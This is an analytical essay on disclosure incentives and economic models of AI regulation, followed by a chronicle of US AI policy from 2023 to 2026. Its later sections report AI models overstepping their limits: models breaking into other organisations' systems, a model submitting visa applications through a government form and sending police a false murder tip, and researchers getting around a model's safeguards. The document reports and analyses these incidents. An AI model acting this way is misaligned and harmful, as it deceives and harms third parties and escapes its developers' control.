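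When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that has not tested cannot prove that it has no results. If other firms test, buyers will assume that a silent firm has found something bad, and it will earn only $9 million. Testing is then worth $8 million to the firm. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth $1.5 million to the firm and its buyers together. Voluntary disclosure is therefore better if a test costs between $1 million and $1.5 million, because firms run worthwhile tests that they would skip under a duty to disclose. If a test costs $3 million, voluntary disclosure is worse, because firms pay for the test mainly to avoid suspicion.

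Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found this kind of excess in an earlier model and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. But buyers may need to be free to keep quiet, since otherwise they might not look for useful information at all. An oil company, for instance, has little reason to survey land if it must tell the owner what it finds before buying.

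These results apply only in part to AI. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to be wary of an untested model and may even want the dangerous capability. A regulator would therefore have to press developers to test. Polinsky and Shavell say that mandatory disclosure would clearly be best if a government could also fully control how much firms test, but they doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about what testing would involve.

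A duty to report also requires a way to find out what a company knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no results, but that the state can sometimes discover them by demanding documents and questioning people under oath. An AI company that never ran a test has no documents to hand over, though its engineers may still have a good idea of what the result would have been.

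### Weak tests, delays and redactions

Refusing to test is a conspicuous way to avoid evidence. A developer can also test weakly, delay its results or redact them.

A testing requirement has to specify what a company must do, which leaves room for weak tests. Polinsky and Shavell mention US rules that require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer has more freedom than a bicycle maker. It can give the model a few minutes on a task instead of several days, leave out tools that a real attacker would use, or stop testing once it has enough failures to report.

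In the version of the game where 70 percent of models are dangerous, suppose the developer must report its results but may choose its own test. It does best with a test that catches only about 36 percent of dangerous models. The regulator knows exactly how weak this test is. But a model that passes is dangerous with a probability just under 0.6, which is barely low enough to make the strict rule seem not worth its cost, so the regulator leaves the model alone. The developer expects to lose about $0.6 million, compared with $1.7 million from a perfect test, and the regulator's loss returns to almost $6 million.

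A minimum standard requiring the test to catch 90 percent of dangerous models would reduce the regulator's loss to about $4.5 million, and the developer would still prefer that test to no test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) reach a similar conclusion about sellers who choose how to test what they sell. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard sellers have to meet.

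Delaying publication can be even more profitable than never publishing. If the regulator sets its rule for the next period on a known date, a developer with a dangerous model can wait until the day after to publish its evidence. It avoids the strict rule for that period and still earns its $3 million, worth $2.7 million today. British utilities had a similar reason to save a cost-cutting idea for the first day of a new price cap. The developer can also easily explain the delay for a while, because thorough testing takes time and outsiders cannot tell whether it has finished. The main risk is that a rival will publish first and win the customers.

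Redaction lets a company publish a document while withholding parts of it. Readers cannot assume the worst about every redacted passage, because some contain real trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. If they could, companies would redact very little. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should not take trade secrecy claims at face value, since companies can use them to hide decisions that serve their own interests at the public's expense. They also point out that a company can release some facts to everyone and show others only to particular audiences.

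A company can hide a result by publishing it among too many others. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A regulator with a small staff is in much the same position when a developer sends it a long report with a short summary. The regulator can allow for the developer's selection of favourable results, but it still doesn't learn what the others were.

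If a regulator reads a developer's full results in confidence, competitors learn nothing from them, which removes one of the obstacles to unravelling. But in the disclosure game the developer faces no threat from rivals. It is hiding the evidence from the regulator, so a promise of confidentiality would not persuade it to disclose. Selective disclosure can even make hiding more profitable, since a developer that privately demonstrates a dangerous ability to a few large customers may earn most of the $3 million without the regulator finding out.

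## Models of AI regulation with better-informed developers, 2021–2026

In the disclosure game, the developer knows whether its model is dangerous, and the regulator depends on the developer for proof. Few formal models of AI regulation make both assumptions. Some assume that nobody knows the risks until people use the technology, and others let firms advise the regulator but not prove anything. These assumptions largely determine whether the regulator needs to commit itself in advance.

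In the simplest models, firms have no private information about the danger. In 2021 the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled firms racing to build a powerful AI system. Each firm could take precautions or skip them to go faster. Firms could first pledge to be careful, and either their peers or an institution would punish those that broke the pledge. Such pledges could make the race safer without a general rule that would also slow down harmless projects. In this model the firms make the commitment, and it works only if someone notices when they break it.

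In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the regulator commits to a safety standard before the developer of a general-purpose AI model and the company adapting it act. A weak standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the product less safe than no standard, because the developer leaves the safety work to that company. A stronger standard for both can benefit both, since each can then rely on the other to do its share.

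### Testing before full release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator and a developer who don't know how much harm a new AI system will do. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is. The regulator either approves the system for everyone or limits it to a trial with a certain number of users. Everyone sees the results of the trial, and the regulator then approves or withdraws the system.

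Suppose 100 million people would each gain $100 from using the system. The regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case each user would cause $1,500 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $450 per user, so immediate release would have an expected net cost to society of $35 billion. A trial with 20 million users would certainly show whether the system is safe. A smaller trial, with n million users, would show this with probability √(n/20).

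The best trial has 5 million users. It costs society $1.75 billion on average and has a 50 percent chance of giving a clear result. A clear result is worth $7 billion, because 70 percent of the time it would allow a release worth $10 billion. The trial is therefore worth $3.5 billion, twice its cost.

Making an overconfident developer pay for any harm would not be enough. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 5 percent expects to pay only $75 per user, so it would still release the system to everyone. The regulator could charge more optimistic developers a higher tax, but they would then pretend to be worried to avoid it. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because an overconfident developer wants at least as many users as the regulator will allow, so the regulator does not need to know how confident it is.

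The regulator will still want to make the second decision when the time comes. If the trial shows that the system is safe, approving it brings $10 billion. If it shows that the system is dangerous, full release would cost $140 billion. If the trial is inconclusive, the regulator still expects release to cost $35 billion, so it keeps the system off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore describe their policy as "without commitment". A developer also has a reason to cooperate with the trial, because it cannot sell widely until the regulator has seen a good result.

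The policy needs no promises because the developer cannot hide or distort the results. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that their trial produces information neither side had before, which is a different problem from extracting a developer's secrets. A developer that already knew its system was dangerous would want a trial that looked reassuring. In the model, a trial either reveals the risk or visibly fails to, so a weak test can never be mistaken for evidence of safety.

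The model also makes withdrawal easy, although some of the 5 million users might have come to depend on the system. It begins after the developer has built the system, so it leaves out any investment that fear of withdrawal would have discouraged.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real case of a limited release designed to reveal risks. It fits their model only partly, because Anthropic already knew of the main danger before it gave anyone access.

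### Advice from competing firms

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, assume that firms know whether a new technology would do harm but cannot prove it. The regulator asks for their advice and then decides whether to allow the technology. The regulator cannot commit to a decision in advance or pay firms for honest advice. Callander and Li intend the model for innovations that are hard to reverse and could do great damage, and they mention advanced AI as an example.

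Each firm would develop its own product from the technology, and only the best product would sell. The firms know how good all these products would be, while the regulator knows only how likely each level of quality is. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market. The others are entrants, which earn nothing unless the regulator allows the technology.

An entrant recommends the technology whenever its own product would win the market, even if that product would be harmful, so the regulator cannot learn from its recommendation whether the technology is safe. The incumbent has an existing business to lose, so it recommends the technology only if its new product would be better than both its old one and its rivals' new ones. The regulator can therefore trust the incumbent's recommendation. But the incumbent will oppose a beneficial technology if a rival would win the market with it.

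As the number of firms grows, the incumbent is less likely to have the best new product. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator is so afraid of harm that it approves the technology only on the incumbent's advice. With five firms, the incumbent would have the best new product one time in five, so the regulator would hear about only a fifth of the beneficial technologies.

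| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the existing one | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

A regulator that is less afraid of harm will eventually approve the technology by default, because the best of many products is probably a good one. Competition then causes the opposite mistake. If an entrant recommends the technology, the regulator sticks to its default and ignores the incumbent's objections, so it approves some harmful technologies that the incumbent could have warned it about.

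In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, by contrast, competition almost ended the hiding of ability. Able workers revealed themselves by producing more than less able workers could. In Callander and Li's model, firms only talk, so an entrant with a bad product can make the same claims as one with a good product. The experiment also gave each worker a separate deal, whereas approval of a new technology opens the market to every firm, so an incumbent that speaks up may help a rival replace it. The workers who did best had two firms bidding for them, while firms seeking approval have only one regulator to turn to.

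The two findings therefore apply to different situations. A developer that wants approval for its own model and has test results to show is more like the worker. Callander and Li's result is more relevant when a government asks companies whether to allow a whole class of models.

Callander and Li's result also depends on which firms choose to speak. With three or more firms, the regulator can spot a single liar if the others tell the truth, so it is also an equilibrium for every firm to be honest. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it relies on firms that have nothing to gain from the decision, and they think such firms would not bother to lobby. A regulator that could question those firms under oath might learn more from a crowded industry than the model predicts.

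Callander and Li propose, as one remedy, temporarily protecting the incumbent from competition. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 million a year from its existing product and would earn $150 million a year from one using the new technology, but would then lose the market to a rival. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, it will recommend the technology only if the regulator keeps rivals out for at least 11 years. Callander and Li compare this protection to a patent, except that it goes to the firm that lost the innovation race.

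The analysis assumes that the regulator can grant protection for a fixed term, but leaves out the regulator's incentive to end the term early. Once the incumbent has revealed that the technology is good, the public would gain from letting the better rival in at once, just as it would gain from cancelling the patents in Kydland and Prescott's example. A regulator that could not commit to the full term would therefore have little to offer the incumbent.

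### A cap on development

A regulator may not know what a developer is able to find out. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a firm that develops a technology step by step and learns privately about its dangers along the way. The firm can stop at any point but cannot undo what it has done, and it wants to go further than the regulator would on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that guarantees the best worst-case outcome, whatever the firm might learn and however quickly.

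The best rule charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, lets it develop the technology up to a cap at no further charge, and forbids it to go beyond the cap. Below the cap, the firm can respond freely to what it learns. Because the regulator is more cautious than the firm, it would also want development to stop if the firm became worried enough to stop. A tax on each further step could make the firm stop when continuing would be better for everyone.

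The cap is meant for firms that are only slightly reassured. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm will continue if it is at least 60 percent sure the technology is safe, but the regulator would want it to be 90 percent sure. If a test catches only a third of dangerous technologies, a firm whose technology passes will be 60 percent sure it is safe. Every firm that passes then continues, including two thirds of those with dangerous technologies.

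Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many other rules, the worst case is a gradual version of this, in which each period without a disaster reassures the firm just enough to take another step. With no tax or cap, the expected damage can grow without limit, even if the firm dislikes risk.

The regulator may also learn as the technology develops. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the cap should then respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, rising when the regulator becomes more confident and falling when it becomes more worried. At each stage, the regulator compares the risk of further development with the value of what it expects to learn from it.

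This rule still needs commitment because of the fee. The regulator counts the fee as a benefit, so it allows more development than it would otherwise like and charges the firm for it. Suppose society does best at level 10 and the firm at level 20, and the loss to each grows with the square of the distance from its best level. The rule then sets the cap at 15. Once the firm has paid, the regulator would prefer to lower the cap to 10. A firm that expected this would not pay as much.

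### An adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator cares only about the technology's effects and not about collecting money. They also add time to the model, so people can learn about a technology by using it more widely or by waiting. Wider use risks irreversibly spreading something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits.

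The technology is either safe or dangerous. If v is its effect on society in a given period, the firm receives g(v), where g(0) = 0 and g rises with v at an increasing rate. This covers a firm that bears only part of the harm it causes and one that gets an unusually large share of the gains. Either way, the firm takes more risks than society would want. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator at every scale and date. The regulator does not know what else the firm will learn or how much risk it is willing to take.

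The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the project itself, using only its own information, and sets that path as the limit on how fast the firm may expand it. The firm can expand up to the limit without penalty but faces a prohibitive penalty beyond it. The limit adapts as the regulator learns more.

For example, suppose a firm can supply an AI system to 10,000 or 100,000 users and keeps all the gains but bears only a tenth of the harm. The yearly payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

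| Number of users | Society, if safe | Society, if dangerous | Firm, if safe | Firm, if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | −30 | 50 | −3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | −300 | 100 | −30 |

The system has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. After one year, independent research will show everyone whether it is safe. Users keep the system once they have it, so the firm can expand access but not withdraw it.

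A regulator running the project for two years would start with 10,000 users, which would be worth $18 million on average in the first year. In the second year, the regulator would expand to 100,000 users if the system was safe and stay at 10,000 if it was dangerous. Ignoring discounting, the two years together would be worth $66 million on average, compared with $60 million if the regulator waited a year before releasing anything. Starting with 100,000 users would lose $120 million. But the firm, if left alone, would start with 100,000 users, because it would expect to earn $96 million instead of $88 million.

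The speed limit is therefore 10,000 users in the first year. In the second year it rises to 100,000 if the system proves safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other rule has a better worst case. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the best any rule could do is make the firm follow the path the regulator would have chosen, which is worth $66 million here. So no rule can guarantee more than that.

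The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never delivers less on average. If the firm expands as fast as the limit allows, society gets the $66 million. If the firm goes more slowly, it must have learned something worrying or want to wait for more evidence. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society, any reason that persuades it to hold back is good enough for society too. In the example, a firm that knew from the start whether its system was safe would never release a dangerous one. That would save society $60 million in the dangerous case and raise the average from $66 million to $90 million.

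### Rules the regulator will want to keep

Other rules can offer the same guarantee. Suppose the regulator keeps the speed limit but also promises the firm $10 million for reaching 10,000 users in the first year. Society still gets at least $66 million on average. But now a firm that knows its system is dangerous will release it anyway, because the reward is larger than the $6 million it will lose over two years. A regulator free to cancel the reward before the firm acted would do so.

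A tax on expansion below the limit would weaken the guarantee, because a firm that received only a small share of the gains might keep a safe system off the market.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never has a better way to continue, meaning one that does at least as well for society with every kind of firm, whatever the firm may be learning, and strictly better with some. The regulator ignores payments already made when comparing options. The rule must pass this test even at points that nobody would reach if everyone followed it.

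A rule can fail in three ways:

- The firm may stop or continue in order to influence later rules, because it knows that the regulator has not committed itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to the Coase conjecture, in which a seller who cannot promise to keep prices high loses customers who wait for a lower one.
- The regulator may learn enough to rule out some kinds of firm. It then has no reason to keep parts of the rule that were there only to guard against them.
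- The regulator may lose its reason to carry out a plan as the technology spreads. If it had threatened to hold a firm to 10,000 users in the second year as a punishment, and the system proved safe, carrying out the threat would cost society $50 million.

The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee, except for rules that add payments too uniform to affect anyone's choices. In the example, raising the limit for a safe system gains society $50 million in the second year, and refusing to raise it for a dangerous one prevents $270 million of harm, so the regulator will want to do both when the time comes.

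This is a weaker test than Kydland and Prescott's, which is whether the government would prefer a different policy given what it believes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator changes policy only if the change could not leave society worse off, whatever kind of firm the developer is. So a regulator with a definite opinion of a particular developer might still want to depart from the speed limit.

A regulator might form its opinion of a technology by watching the developer. If a firm supplied nobody in the first year, the planner in the model by Freixas and colleagues would suspect that the firm knew something bad. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator's beliefs about the technology depend on the evidence available at each scale and date, so a firm's caution never counts against it. The ratchet effect comes from inferring what a firm knows from how it behaves, and the theorem avoids the effect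 because the model leaves out that inference.

### What the regulator can see

The speed limit works only as well as the regulator's evidence allows. In the example, the results of independent research arrive after a year regardless of the firm's wishes. If they never arrived, the regulator would keep the limit at 10,000 users, and the guarantee would fall from $66 million to $36 million.

The theorems cover a firm that knows more than the regulator and says nothing. Suppose the regulator now puts the chance of danger at 10 percent and is about to raise the limit to 100,000 users. The firm privately finds evidence that raises the chance to 60 percent. Expanding would cost society $142 million, but the firm would still gain about $4 million a year because it bears little of the harm, so it keeps quiet and expands. Averaged over everything the firm might have found, good or bad, society still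 does as well as the regulator's own evidence allows, but it would have done much better if the regulator had seen what the firm found.

The theorems do not cover a firm that controls what the regulator sees. If the limit depended on the firm's own reports, the firm would want to report good results and withhold bad ones. The regulator would then have to interpret the firm's silence, as in the disclosure game, and the firm would again have to consider how each disclosure might affect next year's limit. An adaptive speed limit therefore works best when the evidence comes from independent researchers or from incidents the firm cannot conceal.

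The model also assumes that a technology that harms society harms the firm too. A firm that could profit from selling a dangerous ability, like the developer in the disclosure game, would expand to the limit even when it knew of the danger. If it also expanded to the limit with a safe system, society would get its $66 million but nothing more, because the firm would never choose to stay below the limit.

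The model also makes the strong assumption that the penalty for exceeding the limit can be as large as necessary without harming the public. In practice, a penalty large enough to deter a major AI company might close it, which would hurt its customers. The US government faced the same difficulty with car makers in 1973. The regulator also has to see how far the technology has spread, which is easier when it is sold publicly than when a company uses an AI model internally.

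Another reason to go slowly, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo, is that it buys time to develop safeguards. They say their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, provided that becoming safe is no easier at a larger scale. But they do not say how fast AI should develop, who should set the limits, or how anyone would enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because continued development taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

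### Firms that shape the rules

A developer may change which rules the regulator prefers by releasing a new system. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (2026), Eilam Shapira, Roi Reichart and Moshe Tennenholtz model a regulator that chooses the rules of a market to make its outcome fair, given the AI systems available to the participants. One participant can release a new system that nobody ends up using. The regulator changes the rules because the new system would make the outcome under the old ones less fair, and the new rules favour the participant that released it. Nobody hides anything, but the regulator can't commit to keeping the old rules.

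Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, worries that the regulator may know what it wants to do but no longer be able to do it. Policymakers learn about a new technology mostly by watching people use it, so the industry grows while they learn. As it grows, it gains political power. Callander attributes this power to the number of votes an industry can influence, its money, its public appeal and where its supporters live. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political donor in the 2024 US election cycle.

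Callander describes a race between learning the right rule and losing the ability to impose it, but does not model it formally. Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose policymakers have a 30 percent chance of knowing the right rule after one year, 60 percent after three years and 80 percent after five, and that their chances of still being able to impose it at those same points are 90, 60 and 30 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of a good rule rises from 27 percent after one year to 36 percent after three, then falls to 24 percent after five.

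A developer that expects its industry to win this race has more reason to grow quickly and less reason to hide what its models can do, because it does not expect stricter rules to follow. An industry win would also undermine an adaptive speed limit, which works only if the regulator can still stop a firm from expanding in later years. But a limit imposed early would slow the growth of the industry's political power as well as its products.

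Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes strong. In the United States, the agency would have some protection because opponents often need more than a simple majority in the Senate to change the law. The industry might still capture the agency, so he thinks it matters whether lawyers, economists or engineers run it. He also suggests keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public support, so that no single company has everything it needs to dominate politics.

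In the best case, he writes, AI companies would compete in politics as well as in the market, and their lobbying would reveal what they know. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier work with Li, in which more competition made lobbying less informative. A divided industry would find it harder to block new rules, but policymakers might also learn less from its lobbying about which rules are needed.

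## How governments changed AI rules after disclosures, 2023–2026

A developer deciding whether to report a dangerous ability can look at what governments did after earlier reports. The record covers only a few years, and elections, accidents and lobbying also lead to rule changes. The case that a disclosure led to a rule change is strongest when officials named the disclosure as their reason and no election or fixed deadline explains the timing.

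### Pledges and compulsory reports

In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their models before release and share information about the risks. The pledges carried no penalties. The government was responding mainly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which anyone could try, so the companies could not have avoided attention by withholding their test results.

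On 30 October 2023 President Biden made some reporting compulsory through Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Its reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. These rules did not limit the models themselves.

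The administration began implementing the duty to report safety test results in January 2024. Companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). Until the government issued guidance, the order covered the results of any relevant tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to hand over. The duty applied above a threshold of computing power, however, so a company could not escape it altogether by avoiding tests.

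A disclosure probably did not cause this change, since the White House had already said in July that it was preparing an order. But companies could see that part of what they had volunteered to do became compulsory three months later.

### A change of president

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 Biden-era measures that he cancelled that day, which also covered Arctic drilling, clean cars and vaccination. It contains general complaints about regulation but no reason specific to AI. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, so the election is enough to explain the revocation.

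Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order loosened the rules and fits Laffont and Tirole's point that one administration cannot bind the next. Trump had opposed the order from the start, so the case differs from Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, in which a government abandons its own earlier policy.

The companies gained from this reversal, but it also showed them that the terms for sharing information might not last. A company that had reported its test results in 2024 could not take them back if the new administration set different terms.

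### Plans for approval after Mythos

For its first year, the new administration tried to prevent AI regulation, including by the states. It issued an order against state AI rules in December 2025 and proposed a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace them in March 2026 (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). By then, Congress had twice failed to pass such a measure.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and within weeks officials were discussing much stricter measures. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used. White House cyber officials had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about the risks of advanced models, including Mythos. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models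 that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

This change is the clearest sign in the American record of a government moving towards stricter rules because a developer revealed what its model could do. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Hassett calling Anthropic's Mythos "the first of them" and saying that any testing would quite likely extend to all AI companies. There had been no election or deadline to explain the change. However, Anthropic's announcement may only have brought the change forward, since OpenAI had a model that raised similar fears.

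If the testing had applied to every company, Anthropic's rivals would have shared the burden, and Anthropic might even have gained, like the inventor in Puller's model. Anthropic had already held its AI model back from general sale, so a compulsory delay might have harmed it less than it would have harmed a rival about to launch.

### Retreat in May and June

By late May, the draft order had been scaled back to create only a voluntary system for reporting advanced models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Trump postponed signing it, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that he had been due to sign on 21 May and that the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry figures.

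Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), let a developer ask the government whether a model was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeded a threshold. The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would set the threshold using classified tests. Google, Microsoft and others had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

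In four weeks the administration went from comparing AI models with new drugs to inviting companies to take part in tests. The government relented in a sense, but it had no existing threat to abandon, and the reported phone calls point to lobbying. Callander's worry about an industry's growing political power fits this episode better than the flood plain example does.

The order also came close to a promise by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing or approval before release. But this limited only the powers in that section, so officials could still restrict a model under another law, and the order gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

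### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

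Officials restricted Anthropic's models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Both explanations may be true, and neither involves a disclosure by Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

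The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Shutting down a popular product hurts its users, and Axios had warned that the controls might persuade foreign governments and companies not to rely on American AI. But according to GovCon Wire, the decision to lift them followed weeks of negotiations, and Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with officials, including one on giving them access to models before release. It is therefore hard to tell how much the government was responding to the harm to users and how much to Anthropic having met its concerns.

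Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The order of 2 June explicitly did not require approval, and it made early access voluntary. By the end of the month, Anthropic had needed approval to put Fable 5 back on sale and, while negotiating, had promised the government early access.

The government's strictest measure of the period followed information from outsiders, so Anthropic would not have protected itself by hiding the weakness. But the response also gave other developers a reason to hide weaknesses, because they could fear what officials would do with the information. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". A company that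 believed this might avoid building a useful ability.

### Voluntary tests and a voluntary accord

In July OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called for hearings in response and said that AI safety could not run "on the honor system". CFO Dive reported that she was also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The disclosures gave supporters of tighter rules an argument but did not produce a new law.

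The companies' disclosures of the break-ins did not change the administration's timetable either. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had completed its testing framework by the deadline in Trump's June order. Trump had issued that order before the companies disclosed the break-ins, so the disclosures did not prompt the framework. The tests were still voluntary a few weeks after the break-ins.

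The White House also intended not to publish the framework, and the companies that had seen it were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework included no process for telling the public about harm a model caused before release. Without a published text, people outside the process could not check whether the government was following the framework, whereas they could have checked the simple rules that Kydland and Prescott preferred.

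On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into or entering systems in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

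The companies' reports about their models probably contributed to the accord, because its promise about hacking matched what the companies had disclosed. But Trump also had political reasons to be seen acting. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and 73 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A voluntary accord let him be seen to act without imposing new duties on the industry.

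### The reporting mandate of 9 October

Ten days later, the government told the companies that reporting was compulsory. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes what led to this. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that, during testing, one of its models had used the public form on the department's website to submit 19 applications for non-immigrant visas in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. Separately, Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

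Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. On 9 October it also gave details to the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group. (Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the group, whose other leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Late that evening Anthropic published its own report, which confirmed the Philadelphia incident and several others but did not go into detail about the other government agencies.

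In a statement the same day, the group's leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the organisations involved, and to help anyone harmed. They then told every company in the industry to report incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and adopt safeguards to prevent a repetition. They said this "notification and remediation process is not optional" and that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

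The statement named no penalty, no means of enforcement and no law requiring companies to report. The leaders did mention a memorandum of understanding between the president and the leading laboratories, apparently the accord of 29 September. Trump had called that accord "morally binding" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government was thus treating a voluntary agreement as an obligation less than two weeks after signing it. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

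Of the federal changes, this one has the clearest link to a developer's own report. The leaders said that Anthropic's disclosure "underscores precisely why" Trump had created their group, and they issued their demands within hours of receiving it. This was also clearly a move toward stricter oversight, since a month earlier the government's framework had lacked even a process for public reports of incidents before release.

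But the mandate is weaker evidence of a ratchet than it first appears. It concerned what models had done, not what tests showed they could do. It required companies to report and repair harm but did not limit any model's abilities, training or sale. The mandate did not clearly cover dangerous test results, and a company that reported one on 10 October would have faced no new restriction under it, unlike the developer in the disclosure game.

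Incidents are also harder to hide than a model's abilities. The State Department had the false applications and the Philadelphia police had the tip, so someone might eventually have traced both to Anthropic. A poor or alarming test result, however, may exist only on the developer's computers. A company may therefore report incidents promptly because it expects to be caught, and still keep its test results to itself.

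The mandate may discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that never searches its old records will have nothing to report, and the statement set no minimum standard for searching. Anthropic, for example, found the visa applications months after its model had sent them. The demand for immediate notice is also a problem, because a company needs time to work out what happened, and officials may later call that time a delay.

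Stan reports that the group held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of the group's leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. The group also ordered a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but it discussed no new laws or rules. So companies were sending in reports before the government had decided how to use them.

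### Thresholds in state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, according to KPMG. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026, and it also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

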